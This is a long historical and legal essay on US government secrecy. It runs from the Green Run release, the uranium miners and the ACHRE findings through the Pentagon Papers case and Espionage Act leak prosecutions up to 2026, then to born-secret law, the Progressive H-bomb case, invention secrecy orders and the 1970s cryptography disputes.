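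The weather was wrong for the test, and the plume hung over the area for several days. Monitors found iodine on plants at up to 400 times the level then considered permissible for long-term exposure, and in animals' thyroid glands at about 80 times the limit. One of the officials responsible later said the contractor's staff had judged the weather acceptable, while another said the Air Force had insisted on going ahead. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, called the risk "negligible" but wrote that his safety staff would resist repeating the test. Nobody at Hanford knew that children absorb most of their iodine from the milk of cows on contaminated pasture.

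The Park Service blames the test for long-term illness in many local people. ACHRE judged that any health effects were too small to distinguish from those of other causes, which seems the better-supported view of this one release. Hanford's ordinary operations released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine between 1944 and 1947, more than eighty times as much as the test, and the neighbours did not know about that either. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Energy Secretary James Watkins was the first official to concede that radiation from the plant could have affected people's health.

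Hanford's staff deliberately kept local farmers ignorant of their testing for iodine in livestock. In 1946 a biologist named Karl Herde spent a day visiting farms as "Dr. George Herd of the Department of Agriculture", escorted by two security agents. He claimed to be testing an instrument that measured the vigour of livestock, but he was looking for iodine, and he held the probe over each animal's thyroid when the owner was looking elsewhere.

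ACHRE accepted that there was a real case for keeping the purpose of the Green Run secret, because a Soviet government that understood the detection method could have hidden its plants. But the committee pointed out that a government can conceal why or how it is creating a risk without concealing the risk itself. Neighbours who knew about a hazardous release could have stayed indoors or changed what they ate. The committee did not feel able to decide whether a warning would have been safe in this case. It also had trouble finding any intelligence benefit from the test, since the Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work never mention it.

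Outsiders learned of the Green Run 36 years later. In February 1986 the Energy Department, the AEC's successor, gave activists 19,000 pages of old Hanford records, and people reading them noticed the strange name in a progress report. What Pozen calls a deep secret had become a shallow one, because they now knew enough to request the test report. The government declassified most of it in 1989. Senator John Glenn then asked the GAO whether there had been other such releases, and it found twelve. ACHRE reported that the count rose to several hundred after the Defense and Energy Departments searched their own files, including nearly 250 explosions in a canyon at Los Alamos.

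### The uranium miners

Official silence also harmed the uranium miners, but hardly any of it came from classification. In 1948 the AEC offered to buy all uranium ore at a guaranteed price, and several thousand men, many of them Navajo, went to work on the Colorado Plateau. Uranium ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas that builds up in unventilated tunnels. Researchers had reported cancer among central European miners as early as 1879, and Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute published a review in English in 1942. In 1951 William Bale and John Harley showed that radon's decay products cling to dust and lodge in the lungs. Their finding raised the estimated dose 76-fold and removed the main scientific doubt.

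Engineers from the US Public Health Service had by then measured more radon in American mines than anyone had reported from European ones. They wanted to keep studying the miners but had no power to enter private mines. Duncan Holaday, who ran the study, testified in court that the owners let them in on the understanding that they would not "alarm the miners". In 1983 he said that "you knew perfectly well you were not doing the correct thing". The first federal warning that ACHRE could find was a 1959 pamphlet, which mentioned lung cancer but not how likely it was. In 1960 a health official, Harold Magnuson, told four western governors that miners were dying of lung cancer at five times the normal rate, *Time* reported. The federal government issued no enforceable standard until 1967. By 1990, lung cancer had killed 410 of the 4,100 miners in the study, compared with the roughly 75 deaths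 expected in an ordinary group of that size.

Officials pressured Hueper. By his account, the AEC's medical chief, Shields Warren, had him ordered to cut the European cancer figures from a 1952 talk to Colorado doctors and, when he refused to attend, tried to get him dismissed. But the committee found no evidence that officials had used national security to justify leaving the mines unventilated. Federal and state agencies mostly argued about who was responsible for ventilating them.

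The AEC acted much faster on beryllium, another metal it needed for bombs. In 1948 newspapers reported deaths from beryllium poisoning in Lorain, Ohio, including those of five nearby residents. The commission set an exposure limit the same month, and its New York office made contractors comply. That office wanted to put similar health requirements into the uranium contracts. Headquarters replied that the AEC lacked the authority, and moved uranium buying to Washington. The legal doubts were much the same for both metals. The committee thought the AEC treated them differently because beryllium made people ill soon after exposure and the press noticed, whereas the miners would not start dying for more than a decade.

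### Fallout that outsiders could measure

Atmospheric bomb tests exposed far more people than the Green Run did, and the government could not hide them. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was much more powerful than the bomb's designers expected, and radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the official danger zone. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September. The boat reached port in mid-March, and the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* published the story two days later. The American government could keep its own files closed but had no control over the patients or the ash, which Japanese scientists promptly analysed.

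Those analyses also revealed a military secret. The physicist Joseph Rotblat used them to work out that much of the bomb's energy came from splitting ordinary uranium, which the United States had not announced. A supporter of secrecy could fairly point out that the measurements used to warn the public about fallout could also help a foreign weapons designer.

In 1958, a citizens' group and local scientists in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth. Fallout contains strontium-90, which the body treats much like calcium, so a child who drinks contaminated milk stores some of it in growing teeth and bones. Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years, so a tooth is a lasting record of exposure. Louise Reiss, the doctor who ran the survey, published the first results in *Science* in 1961, showing that strontium levels rose as nuclear testing increased. Families eventually gave roughly 300,000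 teeth. The survey added to public pressure for the 1963 treaty that banned atmospheric tests, though many other factors also pushed governments toward a ban.

The AEC had been making similar measurements in secret since the early 1950s. Its researchers used a cover story to collect the bones of stillborn infants. ACHRE found good documentation that officials worried about public relations, but had difficulty finding any national security reason for the secrecy, and surviving participants could hardly reconstruct one in 1995. Officials also called studies of milk and urine from downwind of the test site "nutritional studies".

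Officials were as secretive about fallout as about Hanford, so their intentions don't explain why the fallout story came out so much sooner. A harm is easiest to keep secret when outsiders can't detect it or can't attribute it to its cause. Anyone with a radiation counter could detect bomb fallout, and Kodak had discovered it through its film after the Trinity test. Only a few governments could have produced it. The iodine from the Green Run was detectable too, but nobody outside Hanford had a reason to look for it, and less than a thousandth of it remained by the end of February 1950. Plutonium stays in the body for decades, but a hospital patient had no reason to suspect that it was there, and if he developed cancer twenty years later, it would look like any other cancer. The miners' deaths could be attributed to their cause only by counting them and comparing the total with the normal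 rate, and the people who did the counting had agreed not to warn the miners.

### Why the story broke in 1993

The plutonium injections were publicly reported several times before they caused a scandal. The newsletter *Science Trends* reported them in 1976. In 1981 *Mother Jones* published Howard Rosenberg's investigation of another government-funded programme, in which Oak Ridge doctors had exposed cancer patients to whole-body radiation. In 1986 a House subcommittee under Edward Markey issued a report on three decades of radiation experiments, including the eighteen plutonium injections. Spicer writes in *Fallout from Government-Sponsored Radiation Research* that the public "virtually ignored" the subject after Markey's hearings, and she finds it curious that the subject attracted so much attention seven years later.

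Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, identified five of the eighteen patients and published her series in November 1993. The series added few facts about the government's injections, but earlier reports had not named the patients. Welsome described who some of them were and how they had lived, so any family with a relative who had been in one of those hospitals could start to wonder whether that relative had been injected.

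The government also reacted differently. The Clinton administration had been reviewing Cold War secrecy since April 1993, and Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary's department was already declassifying weapons files when an aide told her that the *Tribune* series was coming. She added the experiments to the material she planned to release and disclosed them in early December. On 28 December she called for compensation. Her department had set up a telephone line, expecting a few dozen calls a day. More than 2,000 people rang in the first week, and by early January the line was receiving 6,000 to 10,000 calls a day. The Pentagon, NASA and other agencies announced searches of their own files.

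It is hard to say how much each of these contributed, because they came within weeks of one another and the Soviet Union had collapsed two years earlier. Welsome's work probably did most to make people care. But Markey had already shown that even a congressional report could fail if the department that held the records did not want to pursue it. O'Leary wanted to pursue it, and she could order the files opened. About thirty years passed between the injections and the newsletter, and another seventeen before anyone in power did much about the injections.

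### The committee's findings

ACHRE had thirteen expert members, in fields including medicine, ethics, history and law, and a fourteenth who represented the general public. They held sixteen public meetings and heard more than 200 witnesses. With help from hundreds of officials, they went through hundreds of thousands of documents, many from obscure storage sites, and had important secret ones declassified. According to ACHRE's *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*, the search identified nearly 4,000 government-sponsored human radiation experiments conducted between 1944 and 1974. Only fragments of the records had survived for most of them, so the members chose eight groups of cases to study closely instead of trying to judge every experiment.

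The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments concluded that officials had kept information about human experiments secret because they feared embarrassment, legal liability and public misunderstanding. In a few cases, this secrecy had prevented patients or their families from seeking redress. Where secrecy had a legitimate basis, agencies often failed to keep records good enough to explain the risks later. The committee also found that Atomic Energy Commission officials had told the public that only national security justified secrecy, but had privately applied other criteria.

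The same report contains considerable evidence that secrecy was not the only problem. The great majority of the experiments were never secret. The AEC advertised its programme for supplying radioactive materials to medical researchers, who published many of their results. In 1955 its advisers reported that less than 5 per cent of its medical research was classified. Most of the experiments used small tracer doses that are unlikely to have hurt anyone, but researchers often did not obtain consent. Doctors in the 1940s and 1950s commonly used patients as research subjects without asking them, even in work unrelated to bombs. Publishing the results did little to help those patients, because the readers were mostly other doctors who did the same thing.

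If the plutonium work had been open from the start, the doctors might still have injected people without asking. But the patients or their relatives could have found out in time to complain and sue, which is what officials feared in 1947.

The American Institute of Physics bulletin *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) reports that the committee believed distrust was probably a more serious legacy of the experiments and secret releases than physical injury. That can hardly be true of the miners, several hundred of whom died.

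In its final report of October 1995, ACHRE gave "a qualified yes" to the question of whether similar abuses could happen again. Agencies could still conduct secret research on people, and in some circumstances could waive consent. The committee wanted the government to require consent from every subject of classified research, without exceptions, but it did not propose banning such work. It also wanted a panel of outside experts and ordinary citizens, all with security clearances, to approve each secret experiment or release of hazardous material before it went ahead.

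## The Pentagon Papers and the right to publish secrets, 1971 to 2026

In June 1971, newspapers published parts of a secret history of the Vietnam War. Unlike the radiation files, which Energy Secretary O'Leary chose to open, this history came out against the government's wishes, and the Nixon administration went to court to stop the newspapers. The newspapers won, and American publishers have relied on that victory ever since, but it has done little to protect the people who bring them secrets.

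### A secret history of the war

In June 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered the history that became known as the Pentagon Papers. By then he doubted that the United States could win in Vietnam, and he hoped that a record of how it had become involved would help later governments avoid similar mistakes (Kobrick 2019, *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts*). The OSD Vietnam Task Force wrote the study, and according to its cover letter (1969), McNamara asked only that the work be "encyclopedic and objective". Six people were supposed to finish it in three months, but it took about 36 people a year and a half.

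The letter mentions 43 volumes, but the usual figure, which the National Archives also gives, is 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages. Officials marked the entire report Top Secret, even though some volumes contained public statements. Investigators later established that at least fifteen copies existed. President Johnson knew nothing about the study, according to Nieman Reports' *The Press in Russia*, and President Nixon hadn't heard of it before the leak.

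The first newspaper articles concentrated on 1964 and 1965. In August 1964, after reports of North Vietnamese attacks on US Navy ships, Congress passed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, which authorized Johnson to escalate the war. The study revealed that the United States had been secretly raiding North Vietnam for months before the vote, and that officials had drafted the resolution before the reported attacks. It also concluded that by September, while Johnson was campaigning for election as the candidate of restraint, the administration had decided it would need to bomb North Vietnam. In April 1965 he decided to use American ground troops offensively and hid the change from the public.

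North Vietnam almost certainly knew about the raids on its own territory, so keeping them secret mainly affected Americans, including the legislators who voted for the resolution.

### Ellsberg's search for someone to publish it

Daniel Ellsberg had worked on Vietnam strategy at the Pentagon and written much of the study's section on the Kennedy administration. In 1969 he was at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked closely with the Pentagon and held copies of the study. Leslie Gelb, who had directed the study, was reluctant to let him see it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pentagon Papers*. Ellsberg got access, read the whole study and began photocopying it that year.

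Before going to the press, Ellsberg urged Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, to read the study, and gave excerpts to several antiwar members of Congress, including Senator George McGovern. None of the legislators would release the material. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings, so they could have made it public at much less legal risk than he could. Senator Mike Gravel read part of the study into a subcommittee's record on 29 June 1971, after newspapers had published excerpts.

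In March 1971 Ellsberg gave his photocopies to Neil Sheehan of the *New York Times*. The newspaper spent about three months studying them and published its first article on Sunday 13 June, despite warnings from its lawyers.

### The attempt to stop the newspapers

Nixon first wondered how he could use the study against the Democrats, whose presidents it made look bad. After talking to his advisers, he decided to prosecute the leaker and stop further publication. Stopping publication required a prior restraint, an order that prevents publication instead of punishing it afterwards. Justice William Brennan found no earlier case in which the United States had asked a court to stop a newspaper from publishing information it already had.

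On 15 June Judge Murray Gurfein in New York ordered the *Times* to stop publishing while he considered the case. The *Washington Post* began its own series three days later. Judge Gerhard Gesell in Washington refused to impose even a temporary ban, but an appeals court overruled him by two votes to one. Columbia Journalism Review's *Unnecessary Secrets* describes how, at one of Gesell's closed hearings, government lawyers had brown paper taped over the windows of the courtroom door in case reporters outside could read lips.

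Both judges concluded that the government hadn't shown that publication would seriously damage national security. On 23 June the Washington appeals court upheld Gesell by seven votes to two, while the New York appeals court voted five to three to send the *Times* case back for more evidence. The Supreme Court heard both cases on 26 June and decided them on 30 June. By then the *Times* had been unable to continue its series for about two weeks. Ellsberg was in hiding for much of that time, arranging to get copies to other news organizations.

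### What the Supreme Court decided

The court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three. The unsigned opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971) is only three paragraphs long. It affirms that any prior restraint faces a "heavy presumption" that it is unconstitutional, that the government therefore has a heavy burden of justifying one, and that it hadn't done so here. The opinion doesn't explain what would have been enough. All nine justices wrote separately, and they disagreed about this:

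| Justices | When a court may stop publication |
|---|---|
| Black, Douglas | Never |
| Brennan | When the government proves that publication must inevitably, directly and immediately cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea |
| Stewart, White | When disclosure will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people |
| Marshall | Not when Congress has declined to prohibit the conduct |
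| Harlan, Burger, Blackmun (dissenting) | When the subject falls within the president's foreign relations power and the responsible cabinet secretary has personally found that disclosure would do irreparable harm |

Stewart and White cast the deciding votes. Stewart believed the government was right that some of the documents should not be published, and White was confident that publishing the most sensitive ones would do substantial damage. They still ruled for the newspapers because the damage was not certain or immediate enough to justify a prior restraint.

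White and Marshall also stressed that Congress had passed no law authorizing such an injunction, so the ruling left open what would happen if it did. In 1979 the government used such a law, the Atomic Energy Act, to temporarily stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

White then warned the newspapers that they might still face prosecution. He wrote that he would have "no difficulty in sustaining convictions" under the espionage laws, even on facts that could not justify an injunction, though he did not accuse either newspaper of a crime. Stewart joined his opinion, and Burger and Blackmun broadly agreed with this part of it. Four of the nine justices were open to punishing newspapers after publication, including White and Stewart, who had just voted to let them publish.

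### The harm the government predicted

Solicitor General Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's case, gave the justices a secret brief listing eleven items that he said would do irreparable harm if published. He claimed, among other things, that they would expose active CIA agents, damage talks about prisoners of war, and disclose American intelligence about Soviet intentions. The National Security Archive's *The Secret Briefs and the Secret Evidence* compares each claim with the documents. The archive is a private research group that campaigns for declassification, so it is not neutral, but it prints the passages for readers to check.

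Some of Griswold's claims look very weak when checked against the text. Nearly all the CIA officers named in the study were publicly known leaders of the agency. The one clandestine officer it identified had left the CIA by 1971. A supposedly current military plan for Laos dated from 1961 and depended on sending in American troops, which US law no longer allowed.

Several other claims concerned four volumes on peace negotiations, which Ellsberg had held back because he feared that Nixon would use their release as an excuse to end the talks. The government told the courts that it didn't know exactly what had leaked, and the judges assumed that the most damaging material had.

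Griswold changed his mind, writing in the *Washington Post* in February 1989 that he had "never seen any trace of a threat to the national security" from publication of the Pentagon Papers. He added that people who classify documents mostly worry about embarrassing the government. He still saw a case for protecting details of weapons, and for short-term secrecy about plans and negotiations. The National Security Archive's *Supreme Court Briefs and Opinions* quotes the article.

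He had argued the opposite in 1971 and had seen the secret evidence, so his later opinion deserves a lot of weight. It has less bearing on the negotiation volumes, because Ellsberg never released them and nobody can know what publishing them in 1971 would have done.

The government kept parts of the *Pentagon Papers* secret long after the Vietnam War ended. When the National Archives released the complete report in 2011, about 34 per cent of it became available for the first time. According to the National Security Archive, officials were still arguing just before the release that eleven words on one page needed to stay secret.

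### Why sources go to prison and publishers usually don't

Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917, decades before the modern classification system, and its main provisions protect information "relating to the national defense", whether or not the government has classified it. Section 793(d) covers people who hold such material lawfully, including employees with clearances, and Section 793(e) covers people who hold it without authorization. Both make it a crime to deliberately pass the material to someone who isn't entitled to it, punishable by up to ten years in prison for each offence. Section 793(e) also prohibits keeping the material instead of giving it to an official entitled to receive it.

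By White's reading, prosecutors in a case about documents need to prove only that the defendant acted willfully and knowingly, not that the defendant intended to injure the United States. If the charge concerns information that isn't in a document, they must also show that the defendant had reason to believe it could harm the country or help a foreign one. The act contains no public-interest defence, a rule that would acquit someone whose disclosure did more good than harm. At the court-martial of Chelsea Manning, a soldier who gave hundreds of thousands of files to WikiLeaks in 2010, the judge ruled that her motive was irrelevant to whether she had intentionally broken the law.

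It is less clear how the Espionage Act applies to newspapers. Section 798 explicitly prohibits publishing classified information about codes and communications intelligence. But section 793(e) uses the word "communicates", which Gurfein took to exclude publication because Congress had used "publishes" elsewhere in the act. White took no position on this, but noted that a newspaper could also break the law by keeping the documents. The Supreme Court didn't settle the question in 1971.

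Prosecutors have usually avoided testing whether they can convict a newspaper for publishing secrets. They investigated the *Chicago Tribune* during the Second World War for a story that mentioned American codebreaking before the battle of Midway, but nobody was indicted, as The Hill's *The morality of government secrecy versus transparency* recounts. Sources are easier to prosecute because they have usually signed nondisclosure agreements and don't have a newspaper's constitutional arguments or political support.

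A grand jury indicted Ellsberg for theft and espionage just before the Supreme Court ruled in the newspapers' favour, and his trial opened in January 1973. Prosecutors then disclosed that a White House unit known as the Plumbers had broken into the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist to look for his records. It also emerged that the FBI had secretly recorded Ellsberg, and that a Nixon aide had talked to the judge during the trial about making him head of the FBI. The judge dismissed the charges in May because of the government's misconduct, so the case did not settle whether Ellsberg had a right to disclose secrets.

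In 1985 a jury convicted Samuel Morison, a US Navy analyst, under the Espionage Act for giving satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier to a British defence magazine. President Clinton pardoned him in January 2001. The National Security Archive describes his prosecution as exactly the route White had suggested, but White was discussing newspapers, and the Justice Department didn't charge the magazine. The government charged Edward Snowden under the same act in 2013.

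The clearest exception is Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, which published Manning's files. In June 2024 he pleaded guilty to one Espionage Act count of conspiring with Manning to obtain and disclose national defence documents. The judge sentenced him to the five years he had already spent in a London prison. The government had secured an Espionage Act conviction against someone who published secrets. But because Assange pleaded guilty, no appeals court decided whether the First Amendment should have protected him, so a newspaper could still argue that it is protected.

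### The position in late 2026

Three leak cases in 2026 followed the older pattern. In January a grand jury indicted Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor, on five counts of sending classified information to a *Washington Post* reporter and one of keeping it. Cole, Polantz and Voytek (2026) report in *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter* that prosecutors had not charged the newspaper or the reporter, although FBI agents had seized her phone and computers.

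On 5 October prosecutors charged James Comey, a former FBI director, with two Espionage Act counts over a leak to the *Times* ten years earlier. His lawyers say he is innocent, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026).

On 23 October the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a contractor with a Top Secret clearance. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) accuses him of giving secrets to someone who repeatedly posted them online. The Standard's *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack* (2026) identifies that person as his girlfriend, Aída Chávez, who runs a newsletter. The FBI's affidavit quotes her articles but refers to her only as "Individual 1".

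A week later, Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Espionage Act* called on Congress to reform the law, which the foundation considers vague and far too broad. The foundation campaigns for journalists and their sources. The act's wording partly supports its concern about breadth, since it does not distinguish between an employee who warns the public about a danger and one who leaks to impress a friend.

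### How useful the papers were as a warning

The papers came out about seven years after the secret raids began and six years after Johnson approved offensive ground operations. By 1970, most Americans already considered the war a mistake, according to polls. Publication helped them understand how they had been misled, but it came too late to warn them against entering the war.

The age of the documents also helped the newspapers in court. Justice William Douglas noted that none of the disputed material was more recent than 1968. A leak about the raids in the spring of 1964 would have been much more useful to Congress, but it might have endangered the people carrying them out, and a judge could have compared that danger to Brennan's example of the troopship. Newspapers can therefore win most easily under the Supreme Court's test when a secret is old, which is also when publishing it is least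 likely to prevent harm.

Ellsberg was an insider who might have given an earlier warning. He went to work at the Pentagon in 1964, where he mainly screened incoming information about Vietnam. But he supported the war then and didn't develop serious doubts until 1967.

The internal checks didn't work well either. McNamara, one of the most powerful people in the government, concluded by 1967 that the United States should withdraw its troops and negotiate. Johnson disagreed, McNamara left the Pentagon the following year, and American troops remained in Vietnam until 1973. The leak's most dramatic effect was indirect. Members of the Plumbers went on to organize the Watergate burglary, and Nixon resigned in August 1974 after trying to conceal the White House's part in it.

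### Whether one official should be able to decide

Someone who leaks a secret overrides elected officials or their appointees, and voters can't remove the leaker. Justice John Harlan argued in his dissent that foreign policy decisions belong to people who answer to the public. Chief Justice Warren Burger thought the *Times* had the same duty as a taxi driver to report stolen government documents to the authorities. He objected that the newspaper had studied the papers for three months and then left the courts only days to judge the danger. The Hudson Institute (2010) published a similar criticism, which rejects the common view that the court's decision vindicated the *Times* for publishing.

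Justice Hugo Black replied that the press exists to serve "the governed, not the governors". Stewart argued that an informed public may be the only effective check on a president in defence and foreign affairs, because Congress and the courts do relatively little to restrain the president there. In an essay on OpEdNews, Ellsberg argued that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to keep information secret.

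Harlan's argument is hard to apply to Vietnam in 1964, because Johnson's officials concealed important facts from the Congress and voters who gave him his authority. It is stronger when legislators know about a programme and have approved it. Ellsberg's critics also have a reasonable point, since the elected politicians he approached in Congress could have published the study and chose not to. He showed good judgment in withholding the negotiation volumes, but nothing guaranteed that he would, and the next person to copy a secret file may be more careless.

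## Laws that can make private research secret, 1946 to 1999

The US government can stop people from publishing their own research. Unlike Daniel Ellsberg, whose job gave him access to the Pentagon Papers he leaked, these people may never have held a clearance or signed a nondisclosure agreement. The Atomic Energy Act covers information about nuclear weapons and nuclear materials, the Invention Secrecy Act covers patent applications, and export-control law covers technical data that might reach foreigners.

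### Information that is secret from the start

Congress created the category of restricted data in 1946 and kept it when it rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the definition, which is all information concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium)
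- the use of that material to produce energy

Information leaves the category only when the government declassifies or removes it. The U.S. Code requires officials to keep reviewing what they can release without undue risk.

Unlike the presidential order on classification, the act applies without an official's decision and covers information that the government doesn't own or control. On the government's reading, a physicist who worked out a new weapon design at home would have created restricted data before any official knew about it. Lawyers therefore call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Goodale, who had been the *New York Times'* general counsel during the Pentagon Papers case, pointed out in *‘Born Classified’* (1979) that the government doesn't have to show that anyone classified or leaked the information.

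Anyone who discloses restricted data in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years if the person had "reason to believe" that the disclosure would have that effect. The government can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens, a power it lacked in the Pentagon Papers case.

The Energy Department has rarely applied the rule to private research. It did so in 2001, when it classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex Systems had developed.

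### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the government tried to enforce the born-secret rule against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a clearance, had used published sources and interviews to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates. He thought citizens needed the information to form opinions about nuclear weapons. On 27 February the magazine's managing editor, Samuel Day, sent Morland's article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details.

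The department concluded that a significant portion of the article was restricted data. On 2 March an official offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could appear. The editors refused, and on 7 March their lawyer told the department that they would publish unless a court promptly stopped them. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

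The two sides disagreed about whether the article contained anything new. The defendants said any diligent person could find the same information. Hans Bethe, who had helped show in 1942 that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, swore for the government that the public literature did not reveal the design. Warren agreed with Bethe. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article might save a medium-sized country from wasting time on designs that didn't work.

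In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers case. He wrote that the Pentagon Papers were historical and that the government had given no convincing reason to fear anything worse than embarrassment. In the Progressive case, Congress had also passed a specific law, although he held that he could have issued the injunction without one.

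Warren relied most heavily on what he called the "disparity of risk". He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom but could later be corrected, whereas wrongly allowing publication might help cause a nuclear war. The trouble is that this reasoning would justify secrecy whenever the feared catastrophe is bad enough, even if publication would make it only slightly more likely. Warren found that the article could materially shorten some countries' work on a bomb, but he did not estimate how much it would increase the chance of war.

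Warren also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He was probably right about most policy questions. But Morland and his editors argued that government secrecy was futile because an outsider could discover the secret, and this was hard to prove without showing what Morland had discovered. In a June 1979 recording from MPR (1979), the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, said he could not confirm or deny what other publications had printed. This made it difficult to explain the case to the public.

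The Federation of American Scientists urged both sides to settle out of court. It warned that the same conflict could arise over other technologies, such as genetic engineering, that might produce dangerous knowledge and also need public debate. Warren offered to appoint five mediators with security clearances, but the parties did not agree.

### How the secret came out

Other people soon began repeating Morland's work. Joe Manning, a reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, went to public libraries and published what he found. An investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found two highly technical reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where they had been for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake. Both sides agreed that one of the reports contained all three concepts that the government considered the essential secret.

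The defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction, but in June the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin refused. Warren ruled that the mistake had not put the reports in the "public domain", and that the newspaper and magazine articles were too vague to count. He couldn't tell whether foreign scientists or spies had seen the reports. According to EBSCO, he also wrote a classified opinion, which the defendants were never allowed to read.

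The Energy Department then classified letters about the case. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory had written to Senator John Glenn, listing public sources that revealed the supposed secret, and seven newspapers printed their letter. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, described the bomb's design in a letter to another senator. A Madison newspaper printed it on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the magazine and its editors had been under court orders for six months and nineteen days when the injunction ended. The article appeared in the November issue.

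An appeals court had heard arguments but had not ruled, so no higher court has decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when a writer uses only open sources, or whether information stops being restricted data once someone publishes it. Warren's decision was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and other courts don't have to follow it. The government did not prosecute anyone for publishing the material.

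The injunction failed because outsiders could work out the same facts from libraries and basic physics. It might well have lasted if the article had reported test results that existed only in a company's files.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gives the government another way to restrict private research. An inventor who applies for a patent must explain how the invention works, and the Patent Office normally publishes the explanation. Before it does so, staff screen applications and show potentially sensitive ones to defence agencies. If the head of an agency believes that publication would be "detrimental to national security", the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order.

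An inventor under a secrecy order gets no patent while the order lasts and can go to prison for up to two years for disclosing the invention. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three kinds of order. One mainly prevents unlawful exports and allows other uses, another requires the inventor to treat the material like any other classified information, and a general order covers the remaining cases. The government can impose an order even on an invention that a private person owns and developed without public support, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* notes.

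A secrecy order lasts for up to a year, but an agency can renew it repeatedly. From 1950 until 1979, a national emergency declared by President Truman kept orders in force without yearly renewal. An inventor can ask the Patent Office to cancel or relax an order, but the office forwards the request to the relevant defence agency, which decides. The office expects about five requests a year to cancel an order and twenty to modify one or permit disclosure.

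Those numbers are very small compared with the thousands of orders in force, but they don't prove that inventors have given up. Most orders cover inventions developed with government support, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016), and many of their inventors may have expected secrecy. Inventors can also seek compensation. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force over an order and settled for $63,000 in 2015.

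The latest Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024. Agencies obtained 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before. None of the new orders was a "John Doe" order, the office's name for one imposed on a private inventor, compared with 25 in 2023. *Your patent sucks*, an unofficial video about patents, gives 6,543 orders in force and 18 new John Doe orders for fiscal 2025.

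The Federation of American Scientists noted in its review of the 2018 figures that the government had not released its current criteria for imposing orders. The federation (2013) thought John Doe orders looked open to a First Amendment challenge, but apparently nobody had brought one. The act also depends on somebody applying for a patent, so the Patent Office cannot use it to suppress work that researchers publish without applying.

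### The fight over cryptography

Export-control law requires a licence to send weapons or certain technologies abroad. It also covers technical data, such as design instructions. Under the "deemed export" rule, the government can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a scientist may need a licence to discuss it with a foreign colleague. In the 1970s the export rules listed encryption equipment as a weapon.

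The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had little competition from universities until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for strangers to communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. Other academics took up the subject. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that its members might break export law by publishing papers on cryptography or presenting them at meetings attended by foreigners.

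Meyer didn't mention in the letter that he worked for the NSA, which said he had acted on his own. Hellman was due to attend one of the meetings that autumn with two students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig. Stanford's lawyer said the university would defend Hellman if the government prosecuted him but could not promise the same for the students, so Hellman presented their work himself. In May 1978 the Justice Department's own lawyers advised that requiring licences for the private publication of cryptographic ideas would be unconstitutional, but the government left the rules in place.

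The government also used the Invention Secrecy Act in April 1978 to impose a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. It imposed another on Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle, who had invented a cheap voice scrambler. The inventors and Davida's university protested publicly, which made these shallow secrets in Pozen's terms. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and the other in October.

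The NSA then sought an agreement with researchers. In 1981 a group organised by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could suggest changes, which authors were free to ignore. Davida, who belonged to the group, dissented. Voluntary review avoided a court fight, but an author's employer might be more willing than the author to do what the agency wanted. In 1989, for example, Merkle's employer, Xerox, delayed publishing one of his papers at the NSA's request, until the activist John Gilmore posted it on the internet.

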